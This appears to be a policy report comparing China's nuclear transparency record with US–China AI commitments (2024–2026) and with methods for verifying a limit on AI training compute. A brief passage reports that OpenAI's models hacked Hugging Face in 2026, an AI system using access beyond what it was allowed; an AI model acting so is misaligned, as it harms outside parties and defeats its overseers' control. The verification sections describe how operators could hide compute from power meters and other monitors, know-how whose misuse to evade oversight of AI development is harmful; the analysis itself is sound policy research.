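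A figure for fissile material would reveal less than a warhead total. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts Britain's stock of weapon-grade plutonium at 3.2 tonnes, enough for 800 warheads at 4 kg each, which is about three times Britain's self-imposed ceiling. Zhang estimates that China has slightly less plutonium, 2.9 tonnes, although it has more than twice as many warheads as Britain's ceiling allows. China could therefore declare its plutonium stock without revealing how many warheads it had made, though the declaration would limit outsiders' estimates of how many it could make.

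### What China's report adds and omits

China's most useful additions concern command and alert levels. Its forces normally stay at what it calls a moderate level of alert. If China comes under nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission orders a higher level to prepare for a counterstrike and deter the enemy. China would launch the counterstrike if it suffered a nuclear attack. This suggests that a visible rise in readiness during a crisis could be a warning rather than the start of an attack. But China does not explain what "moderate" means. For example, it does not say how many missiles have warheads on them or how long a launch would take.

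China gives no total for its warheads, missiles, submarines, bombers or military fissile material, though it reports other figures. It says it has published ten defence white papers, held 39 consultations with the United States about a joint nuclear security centre, and given nuclear security equipment worth €490,000 to an international training centre.

The five missiles China names were all displayed at its September 2025 parade: the air-launched JingLei-1, the submarine-launched JuLang-3, and the land-based DongFeng-61, DongFeng-5C and a new DongFeng-31. The list omits two of the most important weapons in outside estimates, the DF-26 and the DF-41, to which Kristensen and colleagues assign 184 of China's 620 warheads. China does not claim that the list is complete.

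### The visit to the 816 plant

In its report, China also describes the diplomats' visit to the retired 816 nuclear plant in Chongqing. The visit was part of a four-day programme in March 2026 that included an arms control seminar in Beijing. China suspended construction of the plant when it was 85% complete, and the Foreign Ministry cites this as proof of China's determination to restrain its nuclear forces.

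The plant is evidence that China once gave up a chance to expand its weapons industry, but it is weak evidence of restraint today. A visit to the two fast reactors in Fujian would have been more relevant to other governments' concerns.

American officials have taken foreign diplomats and academics to working nuclear weapons laboratories to learn about subcritical experiments. Those visits concern a current dispute over whether such experiments are consistent with the test ban, although the United States also chooses what its guests see. The Chongqing tour may still have some value as a beginning. Hartwell and Spilman note that some analysts think disclosures about the past are an easier first step towards openness. China could follow the tour by publishing the plutonium output of the two reactors it shut in the 1980s, which would replace much of the guesswork in Zhang's estimate.

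### The dispute over a standard template

Non-nuclear states want reports they can compare. The most persistent proposal comes from a group of 12 countries that includes Australia, Germany, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria. In the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Enhancing transparency for nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and strengthening accountability* (2025), the group asks each nuclear-weapon state to report:

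- the number and types of its warheads, and how many it has deployed
- the number and types of its delivery vehicles
- the weapons and delivery systems it has dismantled
- how much fissile material it has produced for military purposes
- what it has done to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in its policies

Under the 12 countries' proposal, each nuclear-weapon state would report twice in every review cycle, at least four weeks before a meeting where other governments and civil society groups could question it. The Non-Aligned Movement wants much the same figures. In 2025, 58 states supported an Irish statement on transparency and accountability, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The 12 countries also ask governments to make the annual declarations of civil plutonium they promised. They do not name China, which last sent one in 2017.

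Their argument rests partly on fairness, because nothing comparable to IAEA safeguards checks whether the nuclear-weapon states are disarming. The treaty's original 25-year term gave its other members some leverage over the five. Those members gave this up in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely, and expected more accountability in return. BASIC's *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (2026) explains that reporting has become the main way to judge progress on disarmament because no binding mechanism exists.

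China replies, as usual, that no transparency measure can suit every country. In its 2026 working paper, it supports "equal" measures that states adopt voluntarily and without harming their security. It also wants non-nuclear states that take part in *nuclear sharing*, such as NATO members that host American bombs, to accept obligations of their own.

The proposed template already lets governments withhold information to protect national security, which weakens the security objection. China could leave a sensitive line blank, but everyone would see the omission. The 2013 headings let it discuss transparency at length without visibly omitting its warhead total. This difference may be an important reason China resists the template, though it has not said so.

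Some of the figures could support China's case. If Kristensen and Korda's estimates are right, China would report about 620 warheads, of which perhaps 34 were deployed. That would be consistent with its claim to keep a restrained force that does not threaten a surprise attack. Regular reports would be harder for China than a single announcement, because each would reveal how many warheads it had added since the last one and whether it had begun to keep more of them on missiles.

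The other nuclear-weapon states also have reservations. Russia argues that more transparency can increase strategic risks, and France has not endorsed a specific template. The United States and Britain oppose disarmament benchmarks and timelines. China wants non-nuclear allies to report on nuclear sharing, but the United States rejected a proposal for such reports, saying it was meant to malign American alliances.

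China's opposition still mattered. In 2023 the chair of a working group on strengthening the treaty's review process drafted recommendations on standard reporting and discussion of the reports, but China, Russia and Iran rejected the recommendations. In 2025 negotiators removed a standard template from one draft, then restored it in another with a call for "comparable and numerical information", but never agreed on a text. The 2026 review conference also ended on 22 May without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States, so China was not the only obstacle.

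The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has suggested an approach that relies less on governments to volunteer figures. Independent experts would write a report on each nuclear-weapon state in consultation with its government. The government would then reply in writing and take questions from other NPT members. If China withheld its warhead total, the experts could publish an estimate and invite China to correct it. China could decline, but would have to do so in front of the other members. Governments that have already rejected milder proposals would still have to consent to this one.

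## US–China commitments on AI, 2024 to 2026

The five-power talks have produced shared statements and definitions but no figures, and the first US–China commitments on AI are similar. Between May 2024 and November 2026 the two governments promised to discuss AI, keep humans in charge of some military decisions and open a channel for warnings. They have not promised to share data or allow inspections.

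### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

The two governments issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, both called the talks constructive. Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. They set no date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office.

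The presidents went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's account of the meeting repeated the point about nuclear weapons, so neither government can easily deny making the promise.

A government would break the promise by letting software order a nuclear strike. The promise does not stop AI from tracking missiles, recommending targets or warning a leader that an attack is under way. If such a system raised a false alarm, a human would still make the decision, but would have only minutes to do so and would be relying on the system's error.

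Nobody outside the two governments could detect a breach of the Lima statement. The evidence would lie in command software and procedures, which every nuclear power guards closely and satellites cannot observe. The statement is therefore declaratory transparency, like China's no-first-use pledge. It also required little of either side, since each already had a policy of leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

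### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Under Trump, AI talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the two teams also discussed AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

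Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. The two governments then published almost identical sentences about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. Both announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says "in November 2026".

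The two sides also used different names for the subject. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list refers only to AI. The difference is harmless while both terms cover the same technology. It could matter in a treaty, because specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a limit on those might not cover any system now in use.

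The two governments promised to set up a channel for incidents, but neither text obliges anyone to use it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the channel was meant to ensure that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

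In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The published terms would have allowed Washington either to report this to Beijing or to treat it as a domestic matter and say nothing. The US–Soviet agreement on missile launches leaves much less discretion, and radars and satellites can detect an unannounced launch. An AI system that misbehaves inside a company's own computers may leave no trace that a foreign government could find, so even a firm duty to report would be hard to enforce.

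The channel counts as a notification measure only if the two countries use it. For now, it resembles the hotlines China already shares with several governments.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would let each country learn how the other tests its models, but not necessarily the results for any particular model.

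The talks were still due on 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government appears to have announced separate talks by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised talks. If neither is true, the governments missed the only deadline in any of their AI commitments.

Because the dialogue takes place within the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it, just as arms sales to Taiwan ended the nuclear consultations in 2024. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News.

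### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The September commitments appear in both governments' texts. The two commitments attributed to the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November come from American interviews.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. This is at most a statement of interest, because neither country can violate guardrails that have not been defined.

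Bessent described the other commitment on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing one target, while the other two might permit that and forbid only a machine starting a large attack.

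"Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves 100 machine-selected targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and is involved in every decision but can check only a few of them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Xi's remarks are compatible with what Bessent described, but Xinhua presents them as Xi's opinion, not as something the two presidents agreed on. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", the only place where the Chinese text uses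 his term.

Beijing did report one joint outcome, a decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan may eventually put the AI commitments in writing. Until then, China could deny having accepted the military commitment without contradicting anything it has published. The declaration that Xi and Trump signed with Putin in Shenzhen covers nuclear war but not AI.

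| Commitment | What would break it | Data, notice or inspection | Level of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024: discuss AI risks | Nothing specific | None | Declaratory |
| Lima, November 2024: human control over nuclear use | Software ordering a nuclear strike | None | Declaratory |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue | No exchange by the end of November | None | Declaratory |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Never setting it up; staying silent about an incident might not count | Notice possible but not required | Notification, if used |
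| Shenzhen, November 2026: "minimum guardrails" (American account only) | Nothing, since they are undefined | None | Declaratory |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions (American account only) | A major operation launched with no human involved | None | Declaratory |

### China's proposals for governing AI

China has published more than the United States about how it wants the world to govern AI. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as fields where technology has advanced faster than international rules. It warns that military uses of these technologies are changing the balance between attack and defence, and insists that arms control stay centred on the United Nations. It also condemns countries that restrict others' access to technology in the name of security, an obvious reference to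 American limits on chip exports.

China's 2021 position paper to the United Nations on military AI asked all countries, especially large ones, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The paper relied on governments to restrain themselves and did not propose that they verify one another's compliance.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for ways to test and evaluate AI risks, for countries to share information about threats, and for methods of tracing how people use AI services. Inspectors could use test results and usage records to verify an agreement, but the plan gives no government a right to see another's results or visit its data centres.

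Premier Li Qiang presented the plan and, at the same conference, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to Roytburg, China launched the organisation in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promoted it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partner countries, which matches Roytburg's figure if the 29 include China.

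Many members probably worry more about getting the technology than about checking what others do with it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The IAEA both spreads nuclear technology and inspects its use, so the new body could also take on inspections later. But it could not check compliance with a US–China agreement unless the United States accepted its authority.

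On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new US–China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main channel but that China would keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

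### American resistance to shared rules

The Trump administration accepts talks with China about AI but opposes international control of it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

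Kratsios did not rule out having the two countries check each other. But his position would exclude an international inspectorate with authority over American companies. International inspection is the kind China has accepted most often, at its chemical plants and civil nuclear sites.

Trump has gone further and questioned whether there should be any commitments to check. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Justice Department. Within hours, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) also drew this contrast. In November, Trump moved towards Xi's language by endorsing minimum guardrails, but he did not move towards a rule.

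Xi's position sounds more demanding than Trump's, but so far it has required no concessions from Beijing. Xi has not proposed a limit on Chinese models or offered evidence that they are under control. Roytburg observes that Xi's language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

Two days before the summit ended, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had suggested three steps to the UN Security Council. Governments would first make narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have agreed on a two-country version of the alert system, but not on the ban or the verification systems.

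Rivalry gives both governments a reason to go no further. Bessent said on CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said this competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

One way to check an AI agreement would be to monitor *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. China's clearest response to such monitoring came in a dispute with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market.

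In May 2025 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The aim was to catch smuggling to China. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

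maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it. The chip could delay its response to seem farther away, but it could not seem closer unless someone had copied its secret key to another device.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. Washington had just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for chip tracking, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors", hidden ways into a chip, and to supply documents. It published no technical evidence that the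 H20 had one.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) that such features would be permanent flaws that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He was responding both to China, which had accused Nvidia of hiding these features, and to some American policymakers, who wanted them. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let customers monitor their own chips, including their location, and repeated that the hardware had no tracking feature or kill switch.

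Beijing's reaction is good evidence that it would resist monitoring that the United States unilaterally built into chips. A rival that could switch off China's data centres in a crisis would have a power that inspectors do not have over chemical plants. With location data alone, the United States could learn where China's largest clusters were. The bill offered Beijing no information about American data centres in return.

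The dispute is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a device that both countries designed, examined and installed on equal terms, because nobody offered China one. Beijing also had a commercial motive for its complaint. In the following months, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which helped domestic manufacturers.

That shift limits what monitoring through American chips could achieve. In November 2026 Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. That week the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The fewer American chips China uses, the more any monitoring of its compute would depend on Chinese-made chips, to which Washington could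 not add tracking without Beijing's consent.

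## What the record implies for verifying a US–China AI agreement

Washington and Beijing have made several promises about AI but have not agreed on a way to check any of them. China's earlier decisions about inspection and data exchange are the best evidence of which checks it might accept.

### Twelve cases compared

| Case | What China would reveal | Who inspects or receives it | Same rules for all? | China the weaker party? | Deterrent exposed? | Outcome |
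|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical plants and past weapons work | International inspectors | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Civil nuclear safeguards | Material at sites China offers | International inspectors | No, lighter for nuclear-weapon states | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Civil plutonium declarations | Total stock | All IAEA members | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Accepted in 1997, stopped after 2017 |
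| Test ban inspections | Signs of an explosion | International inspectors | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Signed, not in force |
| Test ban monitoring stations | Tremors, sounds and air samples | All signatories | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted, with long delays |
| Border limits with Russia and Central Asia | Troops, weapons and bases | Neighbours' officers | Yes | No | No | Accepted |
| Border limits with India | Troops and weapons | India | Yes | No | No | Data promised, no routine inspections |
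| Launch notices to Russia | Some missile tests | Russia | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Accepted |
| Launch notices to the United States | Missile tests | United States | Probably | Yes | Slightly | No agreement, one notice in 2024 |
| Three-way nuclear limits | Warhead numbers, perhaps sites | United States and Russia | Never settled | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Standard NPT reports | Warheads, missiles and military material | All NPT members | Yes | Yes | Partly | Refused |
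| Search of the Yinhe | One ship's cargo | Saudi officials with American experts | No | Yes | No | Accepted under pressure |

China has not accepted any measure that would reveal how many nuclear weapons it has or where it keeps them. This is the most consistent pattern in the table. It fits Coe and Vaynman's argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is finding monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not enough to threaten the monitored state's security.

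A measure can fail even when it does not affect China's nuclear deterrent. China has not promised to notify the United States of missile tests, though doing so would expose very little, and it has not given India, another rival, the right to inspect its border troops. China did not give American officials a standing right to inspect a site on its territory in any of the 12 cases. The United States can request a chemical weapons inspection in China, but international officials would carry it out.

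Weakness explains China's refusals less well than Chinese diplomats suggest, because China was also the weaker party in most of the arrangements it accepted. The arrangements it accepted also often applied the same rules to every party, but China opposed a standard NPT report that would have applied to all five nuclear-weapon states.

We cannot tell from twelve cases which feature mattered most. Each case can be classified by four yes-or-no questions: whether Washington would inspect or receive the information directly, whether the rules are equal, whether China is weaker, and whether its deterrent is exposed. The answers can combine in 16 ways, and the cases cover fewer than half of them. For example, we cannot tell whether China would open its nuclear forces to a friendly country, because its agreements with Russia do not cover the size or location of those forces.

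China made all its lasting commitments in the table between 1988 and 2010, before Xi came to power, so they may instead reflect a period in Chinese foreign policy that has ended. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. That might help explain the border agreements, which China negotiated as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

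A bilateral agreement would create a further difficulty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral ones use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. A US–China agreement that did the same would send American inspectors into Chinese data centres, an arrangement with almost no precedent in China's record. One alternative might be inspections led by officials from a third country, which China allowed in the search of the Yinhe.

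### Ways to check AI compute

Anyone checking a limit on AI must confirm that a country's declared computers are doing what it says, and that it isn't hiding other large ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Countries will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

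Most proposals start with declared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would move nearly all AI chips into declared data centres that inspectors could monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones.

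Analysts using satellite images can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by looking for their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI that located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Epoch did better at tracing ownership, linking 15.7 million chips to particular companies.

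A *chip registry* would record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared site. This is feasible today because very few companies can make advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But a registry would miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them. It would also need the cooperation of China's chipmakers. Chips that report their location could help confirm the entries, though Beijing has objected to an American version of this idea.

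Inspectors could then check that the chips are not moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras trained on the chips and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors to a random selection of chips or racks, which they would examine for tampering.

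Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them. Chips draw more power when they work harder, but electricity use is still only a weak clue. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much work a cheating operator could hide from a power meter on Nvidia's A100 chips. By matching the energy use that inspectors expected, the operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the declared capacity. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of it. The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work.

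Re-running work can also prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and gives inspectors its *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors later choose random intervals between snapshots. A sealed computer that both sides trust repeats the training for each interval and reports only whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

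Chips might eventually be able to certify that a training run stayed below a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines sealed areas inside processors that could do this. Nvidia's H100 already has such an area, but the technique needs more research before governments could rely on it for this purpose.

Beijing would also have to trust an American chip to report accurately on Chinese work. There is little such trust now. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that in 2026 China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster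 without using a processor that both sides have to trust. This method does not help find undeclared clusters.

The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes research at the China Institute of Atomic Energy on a similar problem in nuclear arms control, checking warhead components without revealing their design. British, American and Russian laboratories had already built equipment that keeps its measurements secret and displays only a yes or no. Chinese specialists therefore understand this kind of verification well, although Beijing has never agreed to let inspectors use it on Chinese warheads.

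Chinese proposals for AI are more modest. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, recommends emergency contact points, incident reports, a joint technical working group and common methods for testing models. Xiao's article doesn't propose declaring data centres or admitting inspectors. According to another CISS article, mutual transparency about strategic capabilities is likely to remain difficult in the near term. Joint US–Chinese work has also concentrated on rules and risks. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports.

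### Whether nuclear secrecy predicts secrecy about AI

China is behind in computing power, as it is in warheads. Epoch attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China, about 5.5% of the world's total, though the owners of some others are unknown. Beijing has a reason not to declare all its chips, because a full declaration would show Washington how well its export controls were working, might reveal smuggled chips, and could help American officials close the remaining loopholes. According to a 2026 review from Fudan University, Anthropic has warned in a report that Chinese laboratories could use such loopholes, among other methods, to come within a few months of American models.

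However, the inequality that led China to refuse nuclear limits could make an AI limit attractive to it. A cap on the size of training runs would be the same for both countries, and the leading country would usually reach it first. NIPP (2026), the hawkish think tank that also criticises estimates of China's warheads, sees this as a reason for Washington to refuse, because China gains by slowing everyone else down. If NIPP is right, China has more to gain from such a cap than from nuclear arms control, and more reason to accept inspections in return. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would instead make China's disadvantage permanent.

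Fear of espionage applies more strongly to AI. Someone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, has the model itself, whereas an inspector who counts the warheads on a missile doesn't acquire the missile. Even honest inspectors could learn a lot. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. Better analytical tools would make monitoring more accurate but also make spying easier. The monitored country might then share less, which would make its rival less certain and lead it to demand more access.

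China admits inspectors to chemical plants, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 military technologies, suggests that AI's civilian uses will not make it similarly easy to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Civil nuclear plants are hard to tell from military ones but have few other uses, so inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check. Chemicals are common in industry but have only a small role in warfare. Military AI is likely to be hard to tell from civilian AI, and AI is likely to be widespread in both spheres. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect attempts to control military AI to fail because of it.

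A limit on all large training runs would avoid half of this problem, because inspectors would not need to know whether a model was military or civilian. They would still have to enter or monitor data centres where other secret work goes on, so the risk of disclosure would remain.

The survivability argument, the best justification for China's nuclear secrecy, is much weaker for AI. If an attacker destroyed every large data centre in China, China could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, as they can the desert silos, so an attacker would learn little from a list of addresses. The argument could become stronger if armed forces came to depend on a few large data centres during a war. Beijing might then want to hide which sites did military work, even if it could not hide the sites themselves.

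The United States has been secretive in this way too. In the late 1970s and 1980s, it discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the Soviet Union, but many ordinary spacecraft could also disable a satellite. The Reagan administration warned in a 1984 report, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". The Soviet government made similar complaints about American civilian technology and wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States rejected inspection of its space systems even as it negotiated very intrusive inspection of missiles. Its willingness to accept inspection depended on the technology, and it would probably be as cautious as China about AI.

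### A limit on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The agreement requires each country to declare every data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s and to announce its largest training runs in advance. Daley analyses a similar agreement, which requires both to declare large runs but does not limit their size.

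An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that, the work at the limit is:

10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) = about 29 million chip-days

Finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips and at least 320 megawatts, so satellites should easily find a single site that could do it. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years. Such sites would matter only if a government linked about 32 of them.

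Cheating at a declared site might be easier. At a site with 100,000 chips, an operator who hid 41% of the capacity from the power meter could exceed the limit in about two years. With 5.9% hidden, it would take more than 13 years. These figures assume that the results for A100s also hold for newer chips.

Neither government has taken a public position on most of the steps in a US–China AI agreement, so the judgements below are inferences from what each has accepted before. A judgement of "Price" means the government would probably agree only in return for something else.

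| Step | Closest precedent | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Missile launch notices | Accept, if it keeps some discretion | Accept |
| Test verification methods together | US–Soviet measurement of nuclear tests, 1988 | Accept, if it counts as research | Accept |
| List large data centres | Border troop data | Price | Accept for commercial sites |
| Declare the number of chips | Plutonium declarations | Price | Price |
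| Announce large training runs | Missile launch notices | Price | Price |
| Install meters and recorders | Safeguards at civil nuclear plants | Price, and refuse American-only devices | Price, and refuse Chinese-only devices |
| Admit inspectors under managed access | Chemical inspections | Accept international inspectors, refuse Americans alone | Refuse an international body, price Chinese visits |
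| Allow searches of undeclared sites | Chemical challenge inspections | Price | Price, and probably refuse at military sites |

The two governments have already agreed to set up an incident channel but have yet to decide whether to make reports compulsory. An AI agreement could copy the exemptions in China's launch agreement with Russia and allow each side to withhold a few reports a year. China could then protect its most sensitive projects while keeping a general duty to report incidents.

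Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification research a suitable area for cooperation between rivals. Under its doctrine, China opposes developing verification apart from a specific treaty. But in its 2026 NPT report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports setting up a group of scientific experts on nuclear disarmament verification at the Conference on Disarmament. Beijing might therefore join technical tests that did not commit it to inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the official dialogue even further, to exchanging technical practices without negotiation.

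Declarations would be harder for China to accept. A list of large data centres would mostly confirm what satellite images show, and a confidentiality rule like the one in the border agreements would keep the list from other governments. The number of chips in those data centres is more sensitive. China might stop reporting chip numbers as they grew, as it did with civil plutonium, so a promise to declare them would need to be binding from the start.

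Access to American chips is the most obvious incentive Washington could offer. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how China used exported chips, Washington could replace some of its broad bans with narrower controls. This would resemble earlier bargains, in which safeguards helped China buy nuclear technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention preserved its access to export markets. But the offer will lose value as China makes more of its own chips, and many American officials would oppose it. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks.

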